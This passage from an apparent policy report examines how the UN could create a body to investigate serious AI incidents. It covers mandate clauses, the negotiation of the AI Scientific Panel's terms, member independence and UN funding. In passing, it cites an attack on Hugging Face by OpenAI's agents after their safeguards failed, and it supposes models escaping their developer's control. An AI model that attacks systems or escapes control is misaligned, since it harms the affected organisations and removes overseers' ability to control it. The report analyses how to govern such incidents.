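The verbs in the mandate matter most. A body that may "collect" evidence can seek unpublished material, interview witnesses and request documents. When Wenaweser introduced the Syria text, he explained that the mechanism would mainly consolidate what others had gathered and then fill the gaps itself. "Preserve" matters just as much for AI, because a company can overwrite the logs of an incident long before any court or regulator asks for them. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the AI Panel's assessments cover "existing research", so the Panel has very little to assess if nobody has published anything about an incident.

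Sponsors can also write a mandate that covers future crimes. The UN General Assembly's *International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism to Assist in the Investigation and Prosecution* (2017) covers crimes committed in Syria "since March 2011", when the uprising began, and sets no closing date, so the mechanism could also take up crimes committed after it was created. The Myanmar resolution works in the same way. The 2026 report from the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar describes the evidence it has gathered about the 2021 military coup and the civil war that followed. The Human Rights Council did not have to pass another resolution to cover them.

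Leaving out an end date protects a body from its opponents. The Security Council created a joint team with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the chemical weapons ban, to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia ended the team's mandate in 2017 by vetoing its renewal. No single state could block a renewal in the Assembly, but if the mandate had an end date, sponsors would have to win a new majority each time it expired, perhaps after the incident that prompted the resolution had dropped out of the news.

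### Who writes the small print

Terms of reference are the detailed rules under which a body works. The Assembly gave the Secretary-General 20 working days to write them for the Syria mechanism (IIIM), and they were issued as report A/71/755. According to the IIIM's *Founding Documents*, the report covers the mechanism's mandate, methods, legal framework, staffing and funding, and the protection of victims and witnesses. The Secretary-General explained in a later UN report that the mechanism was to work alongside the existing Commission of Inquiry on Syria but to criminal-law standards.

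Leaving the details to the Secretary-General let governments that wanted incompatible terms vote for the same text. Brazil and Argentina voted yes, then asked for limits on which national courts could receive the evidence. Brazil wanted to exclude states that claimed jurisdiction over Syrian crimes without having the suspect on their territory. The Secretary-General's terms allowed the mechanism to share evidence only with courts that respect fair-trial rights and would not apply the death penalty to the offence. Japan and the United States both retain the death penalty, and both had voted for the resolution, which does not mention it. An open dispute over the death penalty clause before the vote could have lost the sponsors support.

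This method drew objections. Cuba's delegate pointed out that member states would have no say over the terms, and Singapore hoped that the Assembly would not make a habit of it. Russia later challenged the mechanism, arguing that its terms of reference went beyond the resolution. The sponsors of the Myanmar mechanism used the same method anyway. The Secretary-General even gave that mechanism its name in his terms of reference, according to a later resolution by the UN Human Rights Council (2019). The Council also asked him to appoint the staff and kept its existing fact-finding mission going until the new body was ready, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Adopts 10 Resolutions and One Presidential Statement* (2018).

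In the AI talks, governments decided the details themselves. They set the number of members and co-chairs, a maximum of three vice-chairs, and how often the co-chairs could brief the Assembly. Governments that want consensus have good reason to do this, because they cannot object to a detail once they have agreed to delegate it. The sponsors of an AI investigator would find it convenient to leave the definition of a "serious AI incident" to the Secretary-General, but they could probably do so only in a text going to a vote.

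### What consensus cost the AI text

The earliest plans for the AI Panel were more ambitious than the final text, which left out three proposed tasks. These appeared in the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised the first consultations in February. Besides producing regular assessments, the Panel would have scanned for future developments, issued early warnings about fast-moving technologies and started targeted research on gaps in countries' capacity.

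The first full draft, known as the zero draft, still had the Panel assessing AI's "capabilities", undertaking analysis and identifying "model biases". Business groups objected to some of this, and the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) asked for a clear statement that the Panel would not conduct new research. It proposed that the Panel "synthesize, distil and collate" the work of other bodies. The final text has the Panel synthesise and analyse existing research, and omits the references to capabilities and model biases. The ICC got most of what it wanted on this point, though some governments may well have wanted the same thing.

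The word "non-prescriptive" first appeared in the second revision, which the UN (2025) circulated in June. The previous version described the annual report only as "policy-relevant", according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, an account by a civil society project that followed the talks. Under the revised wording, the Panel can tell governments that a safety method fails, but it would have little basis for telling them to ban the models that depend on that method.

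The exclusion of military AI is only partly a result of the 2025 talks. The Global Digital Compact already dealt with non-military technology, and the second revision recalled this in its preamble. In the third revision, published by the UN (2025), negotiators made the exclusion explicit for the resolution, and in the fourth they extended it to everything the Panel and the Global Dialogue do. Because armies and civilian customers can use the same commercial model, a government that wanted to keep the Panel away from an embarrassing failure could call the system military.

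Negotiators rewrote the plan for what would follow the Dialogue more often than anything else.

| Version | What would follow the Global Dialogue |
|---|---|
| First revision, 15 May 2025 | A declaration on AI governance for the Assembly to adopt |
| Second revision, 4 June | A chapter on AI governance in the 2027 review of the Compact |
| Third revision, 24 June | A separate Assembly resolution on AI governance before that review |
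| Fourth revision, 17 July | A declaration negotiated between governments, as an input to the review |
| Final text, 26 August | Consultations to agree on "common understandings", as an input to the review |

The third revision came closest to setting out how talks could lead to rules, but it was replaced in less than a month. The fourth (UN, 2025) still provided for negotiations on a declaration, but only as an input to the review. By August, governments had reduced this to consultations on common understandings. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, had pressed for "a clear outcome for the dialogue". It joined the consensus, but warned other governments in its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) not to mistake its flexibility for a willingness to give up its core priorities.

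The first revision had also included a Plenary on AI, a new subsidiary organ of the Assembly that would have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input. Negotiators dropped it within three weeks. The final text also omits four proposals from ECNL and Global Partners Digital, two organisations that work on law and digital rights. In their *Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue*, they asked for benchmarks for auditing AI systems and measures of how transparent those systems are. They also wanted the Dialogue to identify systems that states should prohibit, such as social scoring, and to support the monitoring of AI regulation in every member state.

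Later drafts also made the continuation of the Panel and the Dialogue less secure. Under the second revision, the Assembly would have reviewed both in 2027. From the third revision on, it "may" consider and decide on the continuation of their terms of reference. The new wording does not specify what happens if governments fail to agree. No clause abolishes the Panel, but its members serve three-year terms, and the Assembly would have to appoint their successors.

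Consensus weakened only parts of the mandate. The second revision only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, while the final text requires them to. Governments also have no power to approve the reports of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed an advisory council that would approve the final report, by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. The Panel is arguably freer without such a council. Dropping the word "capabilities" has also mattered little, since the Panel's 2026 preliminary report assesses AI capabilities anyway.

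An unremarkable clause that lets the Panel write thematic briefs "as it deems necessary" turned out to be the most useful. It allowed the Panel to publish its brief on the Hugging Face attack without asking any government for permission. Sponsors of a future body could use similar wording, because a short clause that leaves a choice to the experts may attract less opposition than a list of powers.

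Accepting weaker mandate language to win consensus was probably right for a scientific panel, because it matters more that Washington and Beijing read its reports. An investigative body would lose much more from the same compromise, because it cannot do its job by reviewing what others have already published.

### Two investigations that states accepted by consensus

States sometimes agree to an investigative mandate without a vote. The Assembly did so in 1987 with resolution 42/37 C, the basis of the Secretary-General's Mechanism. Any member state can report a possible use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons. The Secretary-General then investigates and reports the facts to all members, without needing a new resolution for each case. Governments nominate experts and laboratories in advance, and the UN's disarmament office keeps the roster.

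This consensus came after a contested vote in 1982, when the Assembly approved a similar procedure over the objections of the Soviet Union and its allies. The United States was then accusing Moscow of supplying toxin weapons. In the following years, UN experts confirmed chemical attacks in the Iran-Iraq war, and it became harder to dismiss sending investigators as a Western manoeuvre. A contested vote on AI could similarly be the first step toward a text that everyone accepts.

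The Mechanism's best-known case shows how much it depends on the host state. In March 2013 Syria asked the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged chemical attack at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo. France and the United Kingdom asked him to examine other incidents as well. Syria resisted, and negotiations over access took months. The team, drawn largely from the OPCW, reached Damascus on 18 August. Three days later, rockets carrying sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs, a short drive from the investigators' hotel.

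Even then, they needed the Syrian government's permission to visit the new sites, a pause in the fighting and safe passage from the armed groups on the other side. They began work in the area on 26 August, took samples, interviewed survivors and medical staff, and reported on 16 September that the rockets had contained sarin. They did not name the side that fired the rockets, because their mandate covered only whether chemical weapons had been used.

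Much of this design would suit AI. A standing power that any state can trigger avoids a new negotiation after every incident, and a roster could include engineers who would never take a permanent UN job. Not saying who was responsible might also matter less than it did in Syria. In the Hugging Face attack, the world knew whose agents were involved, and the harder question was why OpenAI's safeguards had failed. It would matter much more if an unidentified group ran an agent on rented servers. The delay over access is the more worrying precedent, since computer logs may not last five months unless someone deliberately keeps them.

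In the latest example, the Human Rights Council created an investigative mechanism for Afghanistan by consensus in October 2025, after years of pressure from Afghan and international rights groups. Like the Syria and Myanmar mechanisms, it collects and preserves evidence of international crimes and prepares files for prosecutors. A strong mandate can therefore pass without a contested vote, but in this case the Taliban, who govern the country, do not hold its UN seat. Diplomats of the government they overthrew still represent Afghanistan in Geneva and supported an investigation.

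Both cases had advantages that AI lacks. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned the use in war of the weapons covered by the 1987 text, so the investigators had a rule to apply. No treaty makes it unlawful for a company to lose control of an AI model. In the Afghan case, the authorities with the most to fear had no seat from which to object, whereas the United States and China, which would have the most to fear from an AI investigation, take part in every Assembly negotiation.

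### A draft mandate for serious AI incidents

Suppose a group of states wanted the Assembly to create a body to investigate serious AI incidents, with only powers the Assembly can legally grant. The table lists the clauses they might want and how each would probably fare if they insisted on consensus.

| Clause | Draft wording | Would it survive consensus? | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject: harm | Incidents in which an AI system causes death, serious injury, major disruption of essential services or a cross-border intrusion into computer systems | Probably | Most states could be victims |
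| Subject: near misses | Incidents in which an AI system escapes its developer's control, whether or not it causes harm | Probably not | Host states would call this a matter for national regulators |
| Military AI | The body covers all AI systems, whoever uses them | No | Governments excluded military AI in both 2024 and 2025 |
| Period | Incidents since 1 July 2026 | No | The United States would see a text aimed at OpenAI |
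| Trigger | Any member state may request an investigation | Possibly | The Assembly accepted this for chemical weapons in 1987 |
| Own initiative | The body may also open an investigation itself | Probably not | No government could prevent an unwelcome inquiry |
| Evidence | The body collects, preserves and analyses evidence, and establishes the facts and causes | Only in part | "Establishes the facts" is easier to accept than "collects evidence" |
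| Responsibility | The body identifies the companies, individuals and officials responsible | No | Developers and their governments would fear lawsuits and sanctions |
| Cooperation | The Assembly calls on states and companies to keep relevant records and share them | Probably, with "invites" in place of "calls on" | The request binds nobody |
| Detailed terms | The Secretary-General writes them within 60 working days | Probably not | Governments would want to negotiate the definitions themselves |
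| Output | A public report within 90 days, with recommendations | Only in part | Opponents would ask for a "non-prescriptive" report |
| Duration | No end date | Probably not | Doubtful states would want a review clause |

The clauses likely to survive would create a body similar to the Secretary-General's Mechanism. At a state's request, experts would investigate harmful civilian incidents that happened after the resolution passed, and would report the facts without assigning blame. Australia could have asked such a body to investigate the intrusion into its health statistics database, had one existed then. But the body would have no mandate to investigate if a laboratory lost control of a model and nobody outside the laboratory was harmed.

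The clause on near misses is therefore the one most worth a contested vote. An escape that causes no damage may reveal the same weakness as one that does, while there is still time to fix it. The duty to preserve evidence is the next most important, since a body can analyse logs later but cannot recover what a company has deleted. Sponsors would lose less by giving up the clause on responsibility, because a careful account of the causes would often let readers work out who was at fault. They could also limit the mandate to incidents that occur from the date of adoption. This would exclude the Hugging Face attack, but it would make it much harder for Washington to claim that the resolution targets one American company.

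A contested resolution could probably pass without the votes of the leading AI powers. If the United States and China voted no with 28 other states and 60 more abstained, yes votes from the remaining 103 members would make up 77 per cent of the votes cast, well over two-thirds. But companies in the United States and China hold most of the evidence. Although the Syrian government was also hostile to the Syria mechanism, investigators could gather testimony from refugees and documents that activists had carried out of the country. Apart from the people who work in an AI laboratory, few witnesses could provide similar evidence about what happens inside it.

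Developing countries would decide whether such a majority existed. The Group of 77 and China had 134 members in 2016, more than two-thirds of the Assembly. In 2025 it asked above all for help in building its members' own AI capacity, and it stressed national sovereignty. Sponsors could appeal to the interest in capacity with a clause offering forensic help and training to any state that suffers an AI incident. Many of these states have no institute that could examine a foreign company's model, so the clause would give them a practical reason to vote yes. Sovereignty is harder to accommodate, but a body that acts at a state's request and enters territory only with consent should worry them less than one that chooses its own cases.

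A separate vote on a single paragraph also gives sponsors an option between full consensus and a vote on everything. Under the Assembly's rules, a member can ask for one before the vote on the whole text. A government that disliked the near-miss clause could vote against that paragraph, lose, and still support the resolution or abstain. The clause would stay in the mandate with a simple or two-thirds majority, depending on the subject, while the body could start with much wider support.

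## Appointing the members and keeping them independent

Governments cannot edit the AI Panel's reports, so appointments are their best chance to influence what it writes. Companies can also influence the reports, because they employ many leading AI researchers and fund many others. The General Assembly tried to limit both kinds of influence when it set the rules for choosing members.

### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

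The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to publish selection criteria, hold an open call and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. That was about 65 applicants for each place. Governments could nominate candidates, but the Secretary-General only had to give their nominations "due consideration". Several UN bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), reviewed the candidates, according to Desmarais's *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*.

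The resolution barred UN employees from membership and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. Negotiators settled on this double limit late. A June draft (United Nations, 2025) capped only nationality, so one company could have placed many employees with different passports. The July draft (United Nations, 2025) capped only affiliation, which would not have limited the number of Americans. Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger over inclusion* warned that the final rule might exclude world-class talent. In the end, only the United States, China and Germany reached the limit of two nationals.

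The 40 members come from 37 countries, and 19 are women. But the limit applies to nationality, regardless of where members work. The members from Iran, Latvia, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis all teach at American universities, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, so the Panel is less geographically diverse than its members' nationalities suggest.

Candidates also had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so after appointment. The resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures, although it does require donations to the Panel to be public. It also does not specify who should review a member's interests or what should happen if those interests conflict with the work.

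### The vote of February 2026

The Assembly often appoints experts without a vote, as it did on 12 February 2026 for two members of the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, one of them American. At the same meeting, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the AI Panel. The Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote. All 40 terms end on 11 February 2029, so the Panel could lose its whole membership at once.

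The US representative, Lauren Lovelace, objected to the Panel itself rather than to any candidate. She invoked sovereignty, called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to leave alone technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

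The Panel can only review research, so her warning about regulation describes it poorly. The warning makes more sense as opposition to a first step, since governments may later base rules on the Panel's findings. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado, joined the Panel anyway. If each member had needed the backing of their own government, Washington could have blocked both.

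Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate said the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a managerial post at a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. The Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, where he is responsible for "human-centric AI", and he chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject him without voting against the other 39.

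The United Kingdom's delegate urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

### Should governments approve the reports?

Governments have much more control over two older scientific bodies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research, while the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) does similar work on nature. In each body, a plenary of all member states sets the rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest. Governments also help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. The experts assess the evidence and write the reports, as Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations).

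At the IPCC, 195 governments approve the summary line by line, by consensus. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, credit this process with winning political support for the science, which became the foundation of the Paris Agreement. A government that has accepted every sentence will find it harder to dismiss the findings later. But a government can also hold up a sentence until the others agree to soften it.

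Government approval also takes time. Oweke puts the assessment cycle at six to seven years for the IPCC and three for IPBES. A seven-year assessment of AI released in 2026 would have begun before ChatGPT existed. The AI Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. Its co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that the members had written it in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript. But government involvement only partly explains why the IPCC and IPBES are slower. Their longer cycles also give reviewers time to check successive drafts, which is difficult to do in six weeks.

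The Assembly's oldest example falls between these models. In 1955 it created the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, whose experts are nominated by 31 designated states. Velasco and colleagues write that the committee has kept its scientific authority for nearly seventy years, partly because its subject is narrow and it leaves safety standards to other bodies. A scientific body can therefore keep its authority when governments nominate its experts, but the effects of AI on jobs, security and human rights are a much broader subject than radiation doses.

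During the 2025 talks, developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and a loose link to the AI Panel for giving administrative guidance. Richer countries strongly opposed any such link. This account comes from Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc of 134 developing countries. The division is understandable, because a country with few AI researchers would probably have more influence in a plenary than in a competition for 40 expert seats.

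*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, offered a compromise. The Assembly would elect an advisory council of 40 states for three-year terms. Each region would have seats, and the leading AI countries would be expected to belong. A separate committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the annual report. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority. The final report would need the same majority if consensus failed.

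No single state could block anything under this plan. If all 40 voted, 27 would have to agree before the council could change a sentence. But 14 could block approval of an entire report, and a group of that size is not hard to assemble at the UN. The proposal's footnotes are more attractive because they let a government register an objection without changing what the scientists wrote.

| | IPCC | IPBES | Oxford proposal | AI Panel |
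|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the working rules | Plenary of member states | Plenary of member states | Mainly the founding resolution | The Panel itself |
| Who can change the experts' text | Governments, line by line in the summary | Governments, in the summary | A council of 40 states, by two-thirds | Nobody outside the Panel |
| Time for a full assessment | Six to seven years | About three years | One year | One year |

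Keeping governments out was the better choice for a panel that must report every year on a fast-moving technology. It was also the only one of these designs that gives the United States and China no formal way to delay a report about their own companies. But a plenary also writes rules for the experts and checks that they follow them, and the Assembly did not give that job to anyone else.

### Company jobs and unpublished interests

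According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel and settled for a vague resolution. The co-chairs and vice-chairs must therefore write the rules of procedure they will then administer. Most members have little UN experience and meet mainly online, which makes the job harder.

Oweke also points out that four members work mainly for large US technology firms. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. The limit of two members per affiliation did not prevent this because it applies to each employer, not the industry as a whole. The nationality limit did not prevent it either, because none of the four counts as American.

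The four company researchers cannot control a panel of 40, and they may know things about advanced systems that few academics do. The Oxford proposal would have closed the main expert committee to anyone currently working for a company or a government, while letting up to three people with industry ties join each working group. That rule would have excluded all four researchers, Neznamov, and probably Qinghua Lu, who works on AI safety at Australia's national science agency. A narrower rule requiring members to step aside when the Panel discusses their employer or its direct competitors would keep most of this expertise.

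António Guterres said at the *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that all members would be "independent of any government, company, or institution". Members serve in a personal capacity, so Google cannot formally instruct Barral, who works there, on what to write. But her job still gives her a financial interest, even if she promises to act independently.

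A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden published a broader critique, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). They noted that the report names its donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, without giving amounts or conditions. The report also contains no declarations of individual members' interests. They argued that readers should not have to take the scientists' independence on trust, though they stressed that these omissions are not evidence of capture.

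Their other objections concern method. The report emphasises advanced AI and catastrophic risk, which some of the Panel's most prominent members study, and does not explain how the Panel ranked its topics. It warns that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet relies on benchmark scores and forecasts that often come from developers or people close to them. Tucker and colleagues do not doubt the members' integrity, but without a published method, readers cannot tell whether a topic is prominent because the evidence is strong or because of who was on the Panel.

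They also accused the Panel of smoothing over disagreement, and Ressa's account of the drafting partly supports them. She told reporters that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, and described the result as "the minimum we all agree on". Agreement among 40 experts makes the report's warnings harder to dismiss as alarmist. But a serious concern held by ten members might never appear, even though policymakers may need to know about it before the evidence persuades the other thirty.

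### What the Panel and the UN have answered

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) states in the disclaimer to its July report that it had full discretion over the contents and that they represent a broad consensus. No member has to endorse every point. The United Nations says in its *FAQ* that the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Tucker and colleagues had asked whether governments filter the text as they do at the IPCC, and these statements largely settle that question. Neither statement describes how the Panel decides what counts as consensus.

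The UN says that members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must disclose conflicts of interest, but that requirement alone doesn't let outsiders check whether they have. The UN's page on the members has short biographies but no declarations of interest. In July 2026, the main menu of the website where the Panel published its *Preliminary Report* had no entry for declarations of interest or rules of procedure.

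The issue became more pressing in September, when the Panel published its brief on the attack by OpenAI's agents. On 25 September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the newspaper Byline Times had found close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the newspaper, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties do not show that anyone changed a finding, but they look worse for the Panel when a newspaper uncovers them than when the members have already declared them.

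Other bodies offer several models for disclosure. Tucker and colleagues describe a searchable database of experts' declarations at the European Medicines Agency, disclosure before meetings and in reports at the World Health Organization, and confidential declarations reviewed by a standing committee at the IPCC. The closest model is the European Union's scientific panel on AI, whose 60 experts must each draw up a public declaration of interests, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Panel's other co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a separate review of research that the British government commissioned. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page includes the principles and procedures for that report's expert advisers, which the Panel could build on.

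The Panel is also not fully independent of the UN itself. According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy agenda, to run the Panel's secretariat. They asked the Secretary-General to draw on staff from across the UN instead. The secretariat includes people from the ITU and UNESCO, but the office and its head, Amandeep Gill, still coordinate it. The UN describes this role as "enabling" and says it does not involve directing the scientific work. Tucker and colleagues want the two formally separated. This would be sensible because whoever organises meetings and prepares papers for 40 busy people can influence what they discuss.

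The Panel's next annual report is due for the Global Dialogue in May 2027. Publishing rules and declarations of interest before then would take little effort and would give readers more information for judging that report than they had for the first.

### One head and a professional staff

The Syria and Myanmar mechanisms have no panel of members. The Secretary-General appointed Catherine Marchi-Uhel, a French judge, to lead the first in 2017, and Nicholas Koumjian, an American prosecutor, to lead the second in 2019. Each ran a staff of lawyers, investigators and analysts who worked for the UN. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff from taking instructions from any government or other outside authority, and they need permission to take another job. A Google employee can join the AI Panel and keep working for Google, but an investigator at one of the mechanisms could not normally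 keep an outside job.

This model suits an investigation better than the Panel's. On the day an incident happens, one person can decide which documents to request, and everyone knows who is responsible if the decision is wrong. Confidential evidence is also easier to protect among staff who follow the same security rules than among 40 people with outside employers. The Assembly does not vote on the head, so no government can use a vote to protest the appointment.

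Relying so heavily on the Secretary-General would leave the body indirectly exposed to the veto it was founded to avoid. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, where the veto applies. The United States or China could therefore block a candidate who seemed likely to choose an aggressive AI investigator, though this influence would be hard to use in any single case.

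An AI investigator would also have a recruitment problem that the mechanisms did not. Many of the engineers who understand advanced models have worked for the companies that build them, and some still own shares or are bound by confidentiality agreements. Sponsors could require the head and senior staff to sell their shares in these companies and could keep former employees off cases involving their old company for a few years. A roster of outside experts could fill the gaps, as it does in chemical weapons investigations, if the experts declared their interests before each case.

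### A checklist for judging independence

These questions apply to both a scientific panel and an investigative body:

- Who chooses the members or the head, and can a single government block a name?
- Who pays them now, who has paid them recently, and do they own shares in a company that the body might assess?
- Can the public read each person's declaration of interests, with the date of the last update?
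- Who decides when someone must step aside, and does the body publish a record of those decisions?
- Did the body publish its working rules before it began its first report or case?
- Can a government, a donor, a company or the secretariat change a draft?
- Can a member who disagrees publish a dissent?
- Who can dismiss members or refuse them another term, and would they have to give a reason?

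## Paying for the body

The sponsors of an AI body could fund it from the UN's regular budget or from voluntary contributions. Voluntary contributions can arrive quickly and without a vote, but donors often decide what their money is for. All members pay into the regular budget, in shares based mainly on the size of their economies. That money is harder for a single country to take away, but it has become much less reliable.

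A body with 50 staff to investigate AI incidents might cost only about $20 million a year, on assumptions explained below. The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, of which the United States owes 22 per cent and China 20 per cent, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). At the same rates, the United States would pay $4.4 million a year towards the AI body and China would pay $4 million. A country on the minimum rate of 0.001 per cent would pay $200.

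### A second vote in the Fifth Committee

The Assembly controls the UN budget under Article 17 of the Charter. Its rules bar members from voting on a resolution that needs new money until the Secretary-General has estimated the cost and the Fifth Committee has had a chance to report on it. The Fifth Committee is the Assembly's budget committee, and every member state has a seat. It takes advice from the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, whose 21 expert members the Assembly elects.

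Funding requests for bodies created by the Human Rights Council go through the same committees, but later. The Secretary-General adds up the cost of the year's resolutions and submits one request in the autumn. The United Nations' *Revised estimates resulting from resolutions and decisions* (2025), dated 7 November, covered three regular sessions and one special session. A body the Council creates in March may therefore not learn how many people it can hire until the end of December.

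The regular budget also lasts only one year, so even if a body's mandate has no end date, its opponents can try to cut its funding every December. Human Rights Watch's *UN Member Countries Should Resist Defunding Human Rights* (2023) argued that the Fifth Committee should allocate resources and let other organs decide which activities to fund. In practice, governments that lose the argument over a mandate often reopen it in the Fifth Committee.

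Open attempts to defund Human Rights Council investigations have failed so far. In December 2025, Russia, China and a few allies proposed removing all funding for 18 Council resolutions on investigations in countries including Iran, North Korea and Sudan. They lost by 85 votes to 14, with 48 abstentions, according to *UN80 Reform*, an account by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), an advocacy group. In *Defunding human rights*, ISHR examined similar attempts from 2018 to 2024 and found that none had succeeded. The United States voted for all five attempts to defund investigations concerning the occupied Palestinian territory, and it could try the same method against an AI body it disliked.

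Quieter cuts do much more damage. The Fifth Committee prefers to agree on budgets by consensus, and the advisory committee's figures often become the compromise. The advisory committee recommended cuts that would have halved the staff and budget of the inquiry on Iran, according to Global Issues' *China and Russia Fail to Defund UN Human Rights Work* (2023), though that time a majority rejected them. During the talks on the 2026 budget, Russia and Belarus made demands so extreme that supporters of human rights funding settled for the advisory committee's cuts. *Budget Battles at the UN*, a report for ISHR (Datt, 2025), describes how China and Russia have used both committees to cut funding for human rights work.

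Support can also weaken between Geneva and New York. ISHR counted at least 19 current or former members of the Human Rights Council that voted for an investigation in the Council but then did not oppose defunding it in the Fifth Committee. Different diplomats handle the two votes, and some of these governments may not have noticed the contradiction. Sponsors of an AI body would need to lobby budget delegates as well as the ambassadors who negotiated the mandate.

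The newest mechanism, for Afghanistan, shows what a supportive Fifth Committee will currently pay for. The Secretary-General asked for $14.6 million and 25 posts to carry out the Human Rights Council's 2025 resolutions. The advisory committee recommended 20 per cent less money and only 13 posts, and the Fifth Committee agreed. Ten of those posts went to the Afghanistan mechanism, which the Council had created by consensus. An AI body with powerful opponents could easily start with fewer than ten.

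### When members refuse to pay

Members may refuse to pay their share of a budget even after the General Assembly approves it. The Soviet Union and France refused to pay for UN forces in the 1950s and 1960s, and kept refusing after the International Court of Justice advised in the *Certain Expenses* opinion that the costs were expenses of the UN. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member that owes as much as its contributions for the previous two years loses its vote in the Assembly. The Soviet Union had passed that limit by late 1964, and France was about to.

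The United States demanded that the Assembly apply the rule, and the Soviet Union hinted that it might leave the UN. To avoid a confrontation, the Assembly held no formal votes for almost all of its 1964-65 session and passed only what nobody opposed. In August 1965 the United States dropped its demand, but said that if other countries could refuse to pay for activities they disliked, it could do the same.

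Article 19 still works against weaker states such as Venezuela, which has regularly lost its vote because of its debts. At the end of September 2026, the United States owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to Legis1, which used Congressional Research Service figures. Part of the peacekeeping debt has built up because Congress caps payments at 25 per cent of the cost, while the Assembly charges the United States 26.15 per cent.

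Two years of US contributions at 2026 rates would be about $4.2 billion, close to the $4.26 billion the US owed in total. The actual Article 19 limit is probably somewhat higher, because earlier budgets were larger. Still, the Assembly may soon have to decide whether to apply Article 19 to the United States, which once insisted on it. Few governments will want that dispute over $4.4 million for an AI body, so a US refusal to pay its share would probably go unpunished.

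### How late payments become permanent cuts

The UN has a liquidity crisis because members pay late and it cannot borrow from banks to cover the shortfall, so it freezes hiring and spends less. At the start of December 2025, members owed $1.586 billion in regular budget contributions, and the United States owed 95 per cent of that, ISHR reported. By the end of April 2026, after the new year's bills had gone out, the unpaid total was about $2.8 billion, according to the United Nations.

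In May, the UN's head of management, Catherine Pollard, told the Fifth Committee that the regular budget would run out of cash in mid-August, according to a United Nations summary. In August, the US government told Congress that it intended to pay $725 million, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. In October, India still called the situation "challenging", according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026).

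An old accounting rule made matters worse by requiring the UN to credit unspent money back to members two years later, even if it had arrived too late to spend. Largely because China paid its 2024 contribution on 27 December that year, the UN faced having to return $300 million in 2026, nearly a tenth of its regular budget. In December 2025 governments agreed to deduct the credits of states in arrears from what those states owed, but this reduced the problem by only a quarter. The Assembly overhauled the rule in July 2026, as Onmanorama (2026) reported, but the change does nothing to make members pay.

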